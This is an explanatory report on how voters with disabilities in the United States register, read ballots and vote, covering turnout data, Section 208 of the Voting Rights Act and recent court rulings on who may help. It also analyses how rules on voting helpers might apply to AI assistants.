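# How AI assistants should help people with disabilities register, understand ballots and vote

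## Why voters with disabilities need help and what AI assistants can do

Voting assistance is help with any part of voting, from filling in a registration form to returning a marked ballot to the election office. In the United States, it has traditionally come from another person, usually a relative and sometimes a poll worker. In 2002, Congress required polling places to also offer equipment that people with disabilities can use alone. Many voters now also use AI assistants, which can answer questions, read text or images aloud, or act on web pages for them. These assistants are built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own.

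### How many voters, and how many of them vote

Schur, Quesenbery and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Practical steps towards full accessibility for voters with disabilities* that 40.2 million eligible voters had disabilities in 2024, about one-sixth of the electorate. They base this on six Census Bureau survey questions about serious difficulty hearing, seeing, walking, or concentrating and remembering, and about difficulty dressing or running errands alone. The estimate is probably low, according to MIT Election Lab's *Voting accessibility*, because many people with such difficulties don't think of themselves as disabled. Adding people who live with a disabled person brings the total to 72.7 million.

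A wider definition of disability counts far more people. In *Vote-By-Mail Regimes and the Disability Turnout Gap*, McCarthy, Tanigawa-Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 29,431 adults 24 questions in a survey by the American Civil Liberties Union and Stanford University, and 62.8% answered yes to at least one. The questions covered migraines and diabetes that flare up occasionally. They were deliberately over-inclusive, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a count of people who need help at the polls.

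In the 2024 presidential election, 56.7% of eligible people with disabilities voted, compared with 66.3% of those without, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. In 2000 the gap was about 17 points. Schur and colleagues calculated these figures from a Census survey by leaving out people who skipped the question about voting and scaling the rest to official vote totals. They say this adjustment widens the gap. McCarthy and colleagues report a gap of 4.9 points in the Census survey. When they checked their own respondents against state voter files, they found a gap of 7.3 points, because people with disabilities overstated their voting more than others did. A safe estimate of the gap is between five and ten points.

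### Which difficulties, and for whom

The longest series on voting difficulties comes from surveys for the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that helps states and counties run elections. Just over 26% of voters with disabilities reported some difficulty in 2012. The share fell to 11.4% in 2020, then rose to 14% in 2022 and 16.4% in 2024, when the rate for other voters was 8.7%. Schur and colleagues attribute only about half of the improvement for in-person voters after 2012 to polling places becoming easier to use, and the other half to people with more severe disabilities switching to voting by mail.

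The ACLU and Stanford survey, which the polling company YouGov conducted, produced much higher rates for the same election: 45.5% of in-person voters with disabilities had some difficulty. YouGov surveys people who volunteer for online panels, which tend to overstate uncommon experiences. Waiting in line was by far the most common complaint (29.3%), and software can't shorten lines. Still, the survey is large enough to compare voters with different types of disability. The table shows its results alongside turnout from the Census data.

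| Voters | Turnout, 2024 | Any difficulty in person | Any difficulty by mail | Needed help in person | Needed help by mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disability | 66.3% | 26.9% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Any of the six disabilities | 56.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Hearing | 66.1% | 44.7% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 5.7% |
| Vision | 55.3% | 57.2% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 13.4% |
| Cognitive | 45.1% | 51.1% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 9.6% |
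| Mobility | 57.2% | 45.4% | 13.8% | 18.5% | 10.0% |

Blind voters and voters with low vision report the most trouble voting, both in person and by mail, though the mail figures come from fewer than 300 people. They lack access to print. Nearly 19% of those who voted in person had difficulty reading or seeing the ballot, compared with under 3% of voters without disabilities. Their turnout is also the least certain figure in the table. McCarthy and colleagues checked voter files and found turnout of only 44.7%, the lowest of any group they measured.

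Limited use of the hands is missing from the table because the six Census questions don't cover it. When McCarthy and colleagues asked about it, 6.8% of adults said they had difficulty with things like grasping a pencil. A voter with this difficulty may read the ballot and decide without trouble but be unable to fill in an oval, sign an envelope or fold a sheet of paper.

Deaf voters turn out at almost the same rate as people without disabilities, and they mostly have trouble with conversation. About 12% of in-person voters with hearing disabilities had difficulty communicating with poll workers. Written text solves much of this problem, but not for everyone, because some deaf people's first language is American Sign Language and English is their second.

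Among the disability groups in the Census data, people with cognitive disabilities have the lowest turnout. They were also the least likely to say that the voting process accommodated their disability very well (31%). The surveys provide the least information about this group because a single question, about serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions, covers both intellectual disability and dementia, which call for different help. A person with an intellectual disability may want the choices in plain words and time to think about them. A person with dementia may have voted for decades with settled loyalties but now lose track of a contest halfway down the page, or manage well one week and badly the next. An assistant that reminds this person of a preference comes very close to choosing for them.

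Reports of difficulty while voting leave out people who could not vote at all. In 2024, 15.6% of non-voters with disabilities said they had been unable to vote because they got no assistance, more than three times the rate among non-voters without disabilities.

### From registration to return

In nearly every state, people must register before they can vote. About 5% of in-person voters with disabilities had trouble registering, but that figure covers only people who voted, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. A fifth of people with disabilities said their disability made it harder to get the necessary ID.

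Next the voter chooses how to vote. Some states mail a ballot to every registered voter, while others require an excuse for an absentee ballot, which the voter marks away from the polling place and usually returns by mail. Disability counts as an excuse in all of those states, McCarthy and colleagues note, but many ask for a doctor's note, and some people don't know whether their condition qualifies. In 2024, 46% of voters with disabilities who voted by mail said their disability was part of the reason.

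Voters also have to learn what is on the ballot. In focus groups that Schur and colleagues ran with 14 voters with disabilities, one participant described a proposition that took up 65 pages of the voter guide. Another compared the polling booth to a test that required memorizing names. A common solution is to print a sample ballot, mark it at home and bring it along, though some poll workers have wrongly told voters to put it away.

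A voter at a polling place can mark the ballot with a pen or a ballot marking device, a machine with audio, touch or switch controls that marks or prints a paper ballot. Voters at home usually use a pen, but some states will deliver a blank ballot online that voters can mark with their own equipment and print. Few voters use this option. An election official in Shelby County, Tennessee, told Schur and colleagues that seven of the county's 12,000 absentee voters had used its system for people who can't read print. Smith (2026), in *For blind voters, Massachusetts is one of the most accessible states*, found that few voters there used a new electronic option either.

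A sighted voter who prints a ballot at home can check it in a few seconds, but a blind voter has to ask somebody else whether it printed correctly, and that person then sees the votes.

The most common difficulty for mail voters with disabilities was returning the ballot, which affected 5.3% of them, compared with 1.1% of other mail voters. Returning a ballot may involve a signature, a witness or a trip to a drop box. Several states have recently made some kinds of help with mail ballots a crime. Disability leaders told Schur and colleagues that caregivers have refused to help at all because they are unsure what the new laws cover.

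Three federal laws protect voters with disabilities at these stages. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires every polling place in a federal election to have at least one voting system that gives voters with disabilities the same privacy and independence as everyone else. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids state and local governments from discriminating against people with disabilities in any of their services, including registration, polling places and absentee voting. Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, added in 1982, lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write choose who helps them, though they can't choose their employer or a representative of their employer or union. Many voters want to act independently at one stage and with a helper at the next, and these laws protect both choices.

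### Three forms of AI help

The most familiar way AI assistants help is by answering questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list the races, told it his political principles and compared the candidates for the Senate. Other voters used chatbots for local contests that get little news coverage. For a person who finds official websites confusing or tiring, being able to ask again in different words may help more than any single answer. Chatbots are weaker on details that vary by place. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state gave the example of a Harrison County resident who leaves out the state and may get the rules for a Harrison County in one of seven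 other states.

The second form of help is reading aloud. Blind people have long used screen readers, programs that speak the text coded into a web page. Screen readers can't read text that exists only in an image or on paper, such as a scanned notice or a printed letter. An AI assistant can read a photograph of the letter aloud and answer follow-up questions, such as where the deadline appears. But because a language model composes new text instead of repeating the characters it finds, as a screen reader does, it can skip a line or replace a name and still sound fluent.

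In the third kind of help, the assistant acts for the user. A browser agent is an AI assistant that can click, type and submit forms on websites. The user states a goal, and the agent works toward it one step at a time, checking the page before and after each step. Someone who can't use a keyboard could ask it to fill in a registration form or request an absentee ballot. Mistakes matter more here because a wrong entry goes to the election office as soon as the agent submits the form, whereas a wrong answer in a conversation does no harm until the voter relies on it.

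### Who uses these assistants

Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, reported that 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question in between. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* gives the daily share as 24%. For Pew's June 2026 report, *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. They found that 44% used ChatGPT, far more than any rival, and about four in ten used chatbots to search for information. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a person who types a question about polling hours into a search engine may get an AI answer without asking for one.

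These figures measure general use, and use is probably lower among voters with disabilities. They are older on average, and roughly three-quarters of adults aged 65 and over never use chatbots. Voters with disabilities are also less likely to have a computer or internet access to find out how and where to vote, according to a 2022 survey that Schur and colleagues cite, and they rely more on printed mailings, television and conversation with people they know. Even an assistant that works well will not reach many of the people who need help most.

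### Help that is hard to check

Voters who can't do a task unaided benefit most from help, but for the same reason they are the least able to notice when it goes wrong. An AI assistant could read a printed ballot aloud to a blind voter, who then wouldn't have to show it to a neighbor. But if the assistant misreads a filled oval, the voter can't tell from what they hear, and asking the same assistant again is a weak test. A voter who asks for a plain-language summary of a measure because the official text is too hard to understand can't easily check the summary against that text. A voter with dementia may also forget what they meant to choose, and then they have nothing left to check the assistant's help against.

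Some voters with disabilities can check an AI assistant's work more easily than others. A voter who can't hold a pen but can see the screen can watch each box that a browser agent fills in, and a deaf voter who reads English comfortably can compare an answer with the county's website. Feeling sure of an answer doesn't help much in judging whether it's right. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins University researcher who studies how AI affects behavior, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that reinforces a person's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without necessarily having learned more.

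Human helpers can misread a ballot or slant an explanation too, and federal law deals with that largely by letting voters choose someone they trust. Voters can trust a sister or an old friend because they have known that person for years. They have much less basis for trusting a commercial assistant, whose maker, as Batista pointed out, doesn't disclose how it trained the model or how the model selects its sources.

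## Who may help a disabled voter, and why employers and unions may not

Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act lets any voter who "requires assistance to vote" because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write get help from "a person of the voter's choice" (U.S. Code, *Voting assistance for blind, disabled or illiterate persons*, 2021). The voter can't choose "the voter's employer or agent of that employer", or any "officer or agent of the voter's union". Section 208 became law on June 29, 1982, and took effect in January 1984 for both state and federal elections. The biggest dispute since then has been whether a state may exclude other helpers too.

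### Who qualifies, and for which steps

The text doesn't require a disability to be physical. Congress had considered a narrower draft, which Senator Orrin Hatch read out at the Senate hearings. It would have allowed help inside the booth only if the voter was "blind or physically incapacitated" (LDF, *Excerpts from Senate Hearings*). The final text dropped that condition and added people who can't read or write.

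South Carolina's law is still close to the draft that Congress dropped. It allows help only for people who can't read or write or who are "physically unable or incapacitated", according to the ACLU's *NAACP South Carolina State Conference v. Wilson*, a summary of its lawsuit against the state. A voter with dementia who can read and hold a pen but loses track halfway down the ballot would seem to qualify for help under Section 208 but not under South Carolina's law.

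The voter must need help, but the text doesn't require a doctor's note or set a minimum degree of disability. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its report on the bill, *S. Rep. 97 417* (1982), that a state couldn't refuse help solely because someone could read or write their own name. The committee accepted that states might allow different kinds of help for blind voters and for voters who can't read, as long as both groups could choose their helper.

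Help "to vote" covers more than marking the ballot. Mallika Das, a Texas voter with limited English, wanted her son to translate the ballot for her at the polls. Texas required interpreters to be registered to vote in the same county as the voter, and her son wasn't. The state argued that Section 208 didn't apply, because its own law defined assistance as help with marking the ballot. In 2017 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the state. Judge Duncan (2025), in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, later summarized that decision as holding that the Voting Rights Act guarantees help both before and after the voter enters the booth, and that a state can't narrow the right by redefining its terms. The act's definition of voting includes registration and any other step the law requires beforehand. A voter can therefore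 have help from the registration form onward, including with requesting and returning an absentee ballot.

### Why Congress let voters choose

Before 1982, some states allowed help only from polling-place officials. The National Federation of the Blind told the Senate committee that this took away blind voters' right to a secret ballot and could discourage many from voting.

The committee agreed, reasoning that people who need help are more vulnerable to undue influence than other voters, especially when someone else chooses their helper. Some people give up their vote rather than cast it in front of a stranger. Others vote, but the helper overrides their preference or misleads them into voting for the wrong candidate. The committee therefore wanted to let voters bring a person "whom the voter trusts and who cannot intimidate him".

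Congress saw letting disabled voters choose their own helper as a way to protect them from manipulation. State legislatures now give the same reason for limiting that choice, so both sides in the lawsuits say they are protecting vulnerable voters.

Voters had a right to get help voting before Section 208. In 1965 the Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests in states that had used them to keep Black citizens from registering. Congress extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. Once people who couldn't read were entitled to vote, courts concluded that they were also entitled to help. A federal court in Louisiana reasoned that the right to pull the lever of a voting machine included the right to know which candidate the lever was for. The committee described Section 208 as setting minimum rules for an existing right, and many states already let voters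 choose their helper.

### Why employers and unions may not help

The committee gave no separate reason for excluding employers and union officers, but the best clue is its remark about a helper who can't intimidate the voter. An employer can dismiss a worker or cut their hours, and a union officer may have a say in how the union handles a grievance. A voter who has to tell one of them how to mark the ballot reveals their vote to someone with power over their livelihood. Duncan similarly wrote that Congress had named two groups it feared "might influence vulnerable voters".

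The ban does not cover co-workers or ordinary union members, as the committee made clear. The committee also wanted an exception for small communities whose languages are mainly spoken, such as Alaska Native villages and New Mexico pueblos. Some of these places have very few employers, and in some villages most people belong to the same Native corporation, so a strict ban could leave a voter with nobody to choose. This exception is in the committee's report but not in the statute, so a helper can rely on it only if a court gives weight to the report. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit gave the report no weight.

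Section 208 bars a voter's employer from helping, but not the voter's own employees. Under federal law, someone who pays a personal assistant to help with dressing and meals may choose the same assistant for help with voting. A nursing home resident may also choose a member of staff, unless the resident works there. People with severe disabilities may have nobody else to ask, and several states have restricted help from paid assistants or care staff.

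### Whether states may add limits

Voters and advocacy groups have gone to federal court over limits in at least six states.

| State | Limit on helpers | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | No paid help with absentee ballots, except from an attendant or caregiver the voter already knew | Fifth Circuit upheld the ban in August 2025 |
| Arkansas | No more than six voters per helper | Eighth Circuit ruled in July 2025 that private groups can't sue |
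| Missouri | One voter per helper in each election, except for poll workers and immediate family | Case pending in June 2026 |
| North Carolina | No help with absentee ballots from care-facility staff | Federal judge ruled against the state in July 2022 |
| Alabama | No paid help with absentee ballot applications | Federal judge blocked the ban for voters covered by Section 208 and kept the block in place in October 2024 |
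| South Carolina | No more than five absentee voters per helper, and for many voters only immediate family | Federal judge dismissed the case in September 2026 without deciding whether the limits are lawful |

Limits on how many voters one person may help matter most where many disabled people live together. In the South Carolina case, the ACLU's *Response to MTD* (2025) named two care facilities, MUSC Chester and Union Post Acute, where many residents want help from the same one or two qualified staff members. Once an employee has helped five residents request or return a ballot, any other resident has to find someone else.

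Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Courts disagree about whether a state law conflicts with Section 208 when it bars more people from helping voters than Section 208 does.

Disability Rights NC, which represents people with disabilities in North Carolina, sued over the state's ban on voting help from care-facility staff (*Disability Rights NC v. North Carolina Board of Elections et al*, Eastern District of North Carolina, 2022). The judge ruled for the group without a trial and found that the state's rules "conflict with federal law", according to Mealey's (2022), a legal news service. In his view, Congress meant to guarantee a right that state legislatures couldn't narrow.

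In *Alabama State Conf. of the NAACP v. Marshall* (2024), Judge David Proctor of the Northern District of Alabama threw out most of a challenge to the state's 2024 absentee voting law but let part of the Section 208 claim go ahead. That part covered the rules against paying for help and against handing in another person's application. The state argued that keeping paid workers away from applications prevents fraud. Proctor still found that the law probably violated the Voting Rights Act, according to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Judge upholds injunction against key part of Alabama absentee voting law* (2024). His order protected only blind, disabled and illiterate voters, so the state could keep enforcing the rules for everyone else.

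### The Texas case

Texas passed the law at issue, Senate Bill 1 (S.B. 1), in 2021 with the stated aim of reducing fraud. The law makes it a felony to pay someone, or to be paid, for helping with an absentee ballot. The exception for an attendant or caregiver "previously known to the voter" is vague, and a state election official conceded at trial that having known the voter for about fifteen minutes might be enough. It is also a felony to pay canvassers to seek votes in person for a candidate or measure while a ballot is present. Other sections require helpers to disclose their relationship to the voter and any pay they have received, and to take a longer oath.

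The ban on paid help has made it harder for community organizations to assist voters. La Unión del Pueblo Entero, a nonprofit in San Juan, Texas, has about 8,000 members, many of them elderly former farmworkers with little schooling. MALDEF's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, in which the group's lawyers ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes how members used to bring their ballots to the office, where paid staff helped them one at a time, and how the staff now turn them away. A voter who pays a neighbor $20 for help could also face prosecution, even if the neighbor marks the ballot exactly as the voter asks.

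After a six-week trial, the district court ruled in October 2024 that Section 208 overrides the Texas rules. The court reasoned that Congress had listed the people who can't help, so Texas couldn't add paid helpers to the list. The judge described an employee of a free tax service who translates a client's absentee ballot during an appointment. Even though the client fills in the ballot with the votes he wants, under the Texas rules the employee could go to prison for up to two years and the ballot might not count.

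On August 29, 2025, the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one. It upheld only the bans on paid help and paid canvassing. It threw out the challenges to the oath and the disclosure rules because the organizations lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown the actual or imminent harm needed to sue in federal court. Those rules went back into force, but the court didn't decide whether they conflict with Section 208.

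Disabled voters provided some of the evidence about the oath. Amy Litzinger, who has quadriplegic cerebral palsy, testified that all her personal assistants were uncomfortable with the new oath and declined to help her vote. Jodi Lydia Nunez Landry, who has muscular dystrophy, no longer asks her partner for help because she doesn't want to put him at legal risk. The head of FIEL, an immigrant organization in Houston, said teams of 24 volunteers had shrunk to six.

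Duncan, writing for the majority, called the fear of prosecution speculative. He said the organizations hadn't shown that any helper planned to break the rules or that Texas had prosecuted anyone under them, and that helpers had already sworn the old oath under penalty of perjury. Judge James Graves, who dissented, thought the fear was reasonable. The district court had found that the state's attorney general was already pursuing allegations of fraud by helpers, and Graves pointed out that helpers had to swear they hadn't pressured the voter, which depends partly on the voter's state of mind.

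On paid help, the majority presumed that Congress doesn't override state election rules unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". Duncan found no such purpose in the phrase "a person of the voter's choice". He argued that, taken literally, the phrase would also override laws that bar help from candidates in Hawaii, minors in Michigan and poll watchers in Mississippi. It might even entitle a voter to help from someone carrying a gun or serving a prison sentence. He concluded that Congress had guaranteed voters help from a person of their choice but left states free to regulate who helps.

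Duncan also rejected the argument that listing two exclusions implies there are no others. He wrote that this inference works only when the missing item is of the same kind as the listed items. Employers and unions are listed because of their relationship to the voter, whereas the Texas ban depends on payment.

Graves answered that Section 208 gives the choice to the voter, not the state, and that Congress had already considered exceptions and chosen two. He also distinguished general laws from laws about helpers. A ban on guns at polling places applies to everyone who walks in, and imprisonment keeps people from the polls for reasons unrelated to voting. The Texas ban, however, singles out people because they are paid to help voters.

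That distinction resolves the examples of guns and prisoners, but not the example of candidates. A rule that no candidate may help a voter is a rule about helpers, and on a literal reading Section 208 would override it. This is the majority's best example, because few people would want a candidate in the booth with a blind voter. But the majority's reading sets no clear limit on whom a state may exclude. If a state may exclude people Congress didn't list, it could exclude everyone except close relatives, and a voter without family nearby would have no one to choose as a helper. Graves complained that the majority had said little about what remained of Section 208.

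The organization's lawyers argued that it was impossible to follow both laws, since federal law allows a paid helper whom Texas forbids. But a voter can follow both by choosing an unpaid helper, so the argument works only if Section 208 protects the voter's first choice of helper, and the courts disagree about whether it does.

The Senate committee expected Section 208 to override state rules only where they "unduly burden" the right to choose, and wanted courts to judge this case by case. Under that test, a ban on paid help might be acceptable for a voter with a large family nearby but unlawful for someone whose only trusted contacts are paid staff. The Fifth Circuit cited the passage as a sign that Congress had modest aims, but didn't apply the test because a committee report isn't law.

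Paying helpers can create a risk of fraud even if most of them are honest. Absentee voters mark their ballots out of officials' sight, and someone whose pay depends on collecting votes has a reason to pressure them. The ban on paid canvassing targets that risk because it covers only people trying to win votes for a candidate or measure. The ban on paid help is much broader. Texas already made it a crime to mark a ballot against the voter's wishes or to suggest how the voter should vote, so the newer ban mostly adds punishment for help that was otherwise lawful. It may still make abuse easier to prevent, because prosecutors can prove a payment more easily than they can prove what a helper said in a voter's home.

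In January 2026, two groups of challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and on June 29 the court refused both petitions. The ban on paid help therefore stands in Texas, but the refusal doesn't approve similar laws elsewhere, as Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court won’t hear challenge to Texas anti-voting law* (2026) points out. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning also binds federal courts in Louisiana and Mississippi, while courts in other parts of the country can still follow the North Carolina judge.

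### Who can go to court

Voters in seven states can no longer sue under Section 208. The Eighth Circuit ruled in July 2025 that only the US Department of Justice can enforce it, according to Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court declines to hear Arkansas case, further weakening Voting Rights Act*. The ruling reversed a 2022 district court win for the nonprofit Arkansas United, which had challenged Arkansas's limit of six voters per helper. The appeals court didn't need to decide whether that limit conflicts with Section 208.

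The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on June 22, 2026. WPSU's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool to protect minority* (2026) reports that it applies in Arkansas, Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota and South Dakota. The same appeals court had also ruled against private lawsuits under Section 2, the act's ban on racial discrimination in voting. OPB's *The Supreme Court avoids taking up a fight over Voting Rights Act* (2026) reports that when the appeals court refused to rehear the Arkansas case, its chief judge, Steven Colloton, a George W. Bush nominee, accused his colleagues of "rendering unenforceable, in this circuit alone, the voting rights law".

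Voters in these states still have the right to choose a helper. But if a poll worker turns the helper away, the voter has to persuade the Justice Department to act, and the election may be over before it does. The Supreme Court may get another chance, in the Missouri case, to decide whether private parties can sue. Thomas Saenz, who leads the civil rights group MALDEF, told NPR that the group plans to eventually ask the court to do so (Michigan Public, 2026).

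Disabled voters may also be able to sue as individuals under the Americans with Disabilities Act or the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. These laws don't help people whose only difficulty is that they can't read, and a second Texas ruling shows that such suits can be hard even for people with disabilities.

The Texas district court had found that nine provisions of S.B. 1 violated the two disability laws. The Fifth Circuit reversed this ruling too, on August 12, 2026, in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (Oldham, 2026). Some of the nine provisions require absentee voters to give an identification number that matches state records. Yvonne Iglesias, who has paraplegia and is blind in one eye, had her applications for the 2022 primary and general elections rejected because she left out the number. The court held that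 she didn't face a substantial risk of another rejection, because she had testified that she now understood the rules better. Judge Oldham, who wrote the opinion, noted that the share of applications or ballots rejected because of the number requirement had fallen from 11 or 12% to 2.7% in eight months. These figures don't show the rate for disabled voters, and local officials had testified that elderly and disabled people were more likely to find the rules confusing.

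The court rejected the challenges to the oath and disclosure rules because it had already decided in 2025 that the same organizations lacked standing. It held that the organizations could sue local prosecutors, who enforce the ban on paid help, but not the attorney general, the secretary of state or local election officials, who don't. It then ruled for the prosecutors because they don't provide voting services and so can't discriminate in providing them. This reasoning seems to leave disabled Texans with no one to sue over the ban under either disability law.

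The court therefore did not decide whether the identification, oath and disclosure rules discriminate against people with disabilities, or whether a ban on paid help discriminates against people who depend on paid assistants. The state could still enforce all of these rules in the November 2026 midterms, as The Arc's *Fifth Circuit Ruling Puts Texas SB 1 Voting Barriers Back in Place* (2026) noted.

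The South Carolina case also failed on standing. On September 30, 2026, Judge Mary Geiger Lewis dismissed the lawsuit by the state NAACP and three voters with disabilities (Hausmann, 2026, *South Carolina voters with disabilities lose key mail voting challenge*). Lewis accepted their account of the facts and called their concern understandable, but found no "realistic danger" that they would lose their vote. She dismissed the case without prejudice, so the voters can sue again.

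Under this approach, a nursing-home resident may not have grounds to sue until there is hardly any time left to do so. The resident may not learn until shortly before the deadline that the only available employee has already helped five people. If the resident waits until after the election to sue, a court may say, as the Fifth Circuit did about Iglesias, that past trouble doesn't prove future risk.

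### Rules in other countries

In elections to the UK Parliament, a voter who can't vote alone because of a disability or inability to read may bring a companion to help. The companion once had to be a close relative or someone entitled to vote in the election, but the Elections Act 2022 allowed any adult to do it. Each companion may still help only two disabled voters in an election.

India is stricter. Its election rules let a voter who is blind or has another physical infirmity take an adult companion into the voting compartment, but nobody may accompany more than one voter on the same day. The companion has to declare that they haven't helped anyone else that day and will keep the vote secret. Neither country's rule singles out employers or unions. A limit on numbers makes it harder for one person to control many votes, but it doesn't stop an employer from helping a frightened worker.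 Section 208 excludes the employer but doesn't limit how many people a trusted neighbor may help.

Article 29 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is broader than all three. It requires countries to let voters who need and request help choose who gives it. It doesn't bar anyone from helping or limit how many voters one person may help. Britain and India have ratified the convention but kept their limits. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it, so American voters can't rely on Article 29 to challenge a state's restrictions.

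## Applying the rules on helpers to AI assistants

No court ruling or statute appears to decide how Section 208 applies to AI assistants. SVCAF's *Artificial Intelligence and the Automated Ballot*, an undated advocacy report, asks whether an AI system is a "person" under the section and finds no election law that addresses software choosing and marking votes on its own. Any answer has to be inferred from the section's wording and rulings on related questions, and a court could disagree.

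A court could treat an AI assistant as "a person of the voter's choice", as equipment like a screen reader, or as the instrument of whoever runs it, such as the voter's employer. The court's decision would affect whether voters have a right to use the assistant, whether anyone has to take the helper's oath, and whether the ban on help from employers and unions applies.

### The assistant as a person

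Section 208, in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, refers to "a person" without limiting the word to human beings. In federal statutes, "person" normally includes companies unless the context suggests otherwise. Section 208 excludes "the voter's employer", which is usually a company or other organization, and this suggests that Congress used "person" broadly here too. On this reading, a voter who picked ChatGPT would be choosing its maker, OpenAI, and a polling place would have to allow ChatGPT unless the voter worked for OpenAI.

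The context points to human beings, though. The U.S. Senate committee's report described someone voters would "bring into the voting booth". State rules on helpers also assume a human. In Georgia, anyone who helps with a registration form must sign an oath next to the voter's signature, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Voting with physical challenges*. Oklahoma requires helpers to write their name and address on the form, according to the Oklahoma State Election Board's *Accessibility for Disabled Voters*. Software can't swear an oath or be deterred by the threat of a perjury charge. An employee of the AI company could sign instead, but would be vouching for a conversation they never saw.

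Other state limits would produce absurd results if applied to AI assistants. An assistant with millions of users would reach Arkansas's limit of six voters per helper almost at once. Texas's ban on paid help with absentee ballots might cover a monthly subscription. A court would probably conclude that legislators had only human helpers in mind.

The conclusion that software isn't a person would also protect voters. An election office couldn't turn away a voter's sister because the voter already has an AI assistant on their phone, and it couldn't offer its own chatbot in her place.

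### The assistant as equipment

Georgia has the closest precedent for treating an AI assistant as equipment. Under the Georgia State Election Board's *Assistive Technology Devices*, a voter who is entitled to help, or the voter's helper, may use an "assistive technology device" to review a paper ballot before it is cast. Any image of the ballot must be deleted immediately. The rule doesn't require anyone to swear an oath for the device, and a helper who holds the phone still counts as the voter's helper. Women's eNews' *For Blind and Low Vision Voters, Barriers Remain* (2026) points out that the rule lets voters use a phone to read the ballot but not to vote.

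The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, supports this approach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program can't be anyone's agent in the legal sense, even if its maker calls it one.

If an assistant is equipment, Section 208 gives voters no right to use it, so they would have to rely mainly on the Americans with Disabilities Act. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and Other Federal Laws* that election officials must communicate as effectively with disabled voters as with everyone else. Officials must provide aids such as accessible technology and give "primary consideration" to what the voter asks for. They must also change their policies where necessary to avoid discrimination, which could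 mean making an exception to a ban on phones in the booth.

This right is weaker than the right to choose a helper. Officials can refuse an aid that would fundamentally alter the voting program or impose an undue burden, but they must then offer another aid that works, if they can. A county might therefore offer its ballot marking device in place of an AI assistant, whereas Section 208 wouldn't let it replace the voter's sister with a poll worker.

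An assistant resembles a screen reader when it reads out the ballot or fills in the oval the voter names, but less so when it gives advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and turned to Anthropic's assistant, Claude. A blind voter could send the same kind of photograph to hear the candidates' names, then ask which one to pick. The Justice Department's guidance lists a "qualified reader" among the aids for blind voters and defines this as someone who reads accurately and impartially. The definition covers only human readers, but it would be a sensible standard for software that does the same job.

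### The assistant as someone else's instrument

Suppose a company puts a chatbot on its staff website and instructs it to help employees with their ballots. If the chatbot counted only as equipment, the employer could use it to give help that a supervisor isn't allowed to give. A court could prevent this by finding that the employer itself is giving the help, or that the chatbot's supplier is an "agent of that employer".

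A lawsuit about hiring software shows how the second argument might work. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a company whose software screens applicants, and every employer rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday under discrimination laws that also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue because, on his account, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote.

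In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that Lin's approach rests on the common law. When Congress uses the word "agent" without defining it, courts normally give it its common-law meaning of someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Chang argues that employers keep the right to control Workday's software, even though they can't see how it ranks applicants, because they can switch off features, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract.

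Section 208 doesn't define "agent" either, so a court could apply the same reasoning to a company that supplies a chatbot to an employer. But Lin's ruling was preliminary, and employers had handed Workday one of their own jobs, screening applicants, whereas helping staff to vote isn't normally an employer's job. If a worker asks a general office assistant about a ballot, its supplier is hardly acting for the employer. Co-workers are also allowed to help, so working for the employer isn't enough to make someone its agent. The case for treating the supplier as an agent is much stronger if the employer has set up the assistant to answer questions about voting.

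It can also be hard to tell who controls an assistant. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on agency law, points out that the companies that train and host the model, the application's developer and the user all shape the assistant's behavior. A court would have to ask who wrote that assistant's instructions and who can read its conversations.

Under the most sensible reading of Section 208, an assistant is equipment when the voter controls it, and an employer's or union's instrument when that organization has configured it to help with voting. The wording is less clear when an employer has only kept access to the voter's conversations with the assistant.

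### A conflict-of-interest test for deployers

The ban on employers and unions helps prevent those with power over a voter from learning the vote and punishing the voter for it. A sister who marks the ballot also learns the vote, but she can't fire the voter. Section 208 doesn't require proof of pressure, so even a kind and scrupulous employer can't be the chosen helper.

A human helper in the booth can both see the vote and influence it. With software, these abilities may be split between people, so that one manager can read the conversations while another writes the instructions that shape the answers. A deployer, meaning an organization that sets up an assistant for other people, should therefore count as having a conflict of interest if it holds power over the voter and can either see what the voter tells the assistant or shape what the assistant tells the voter.

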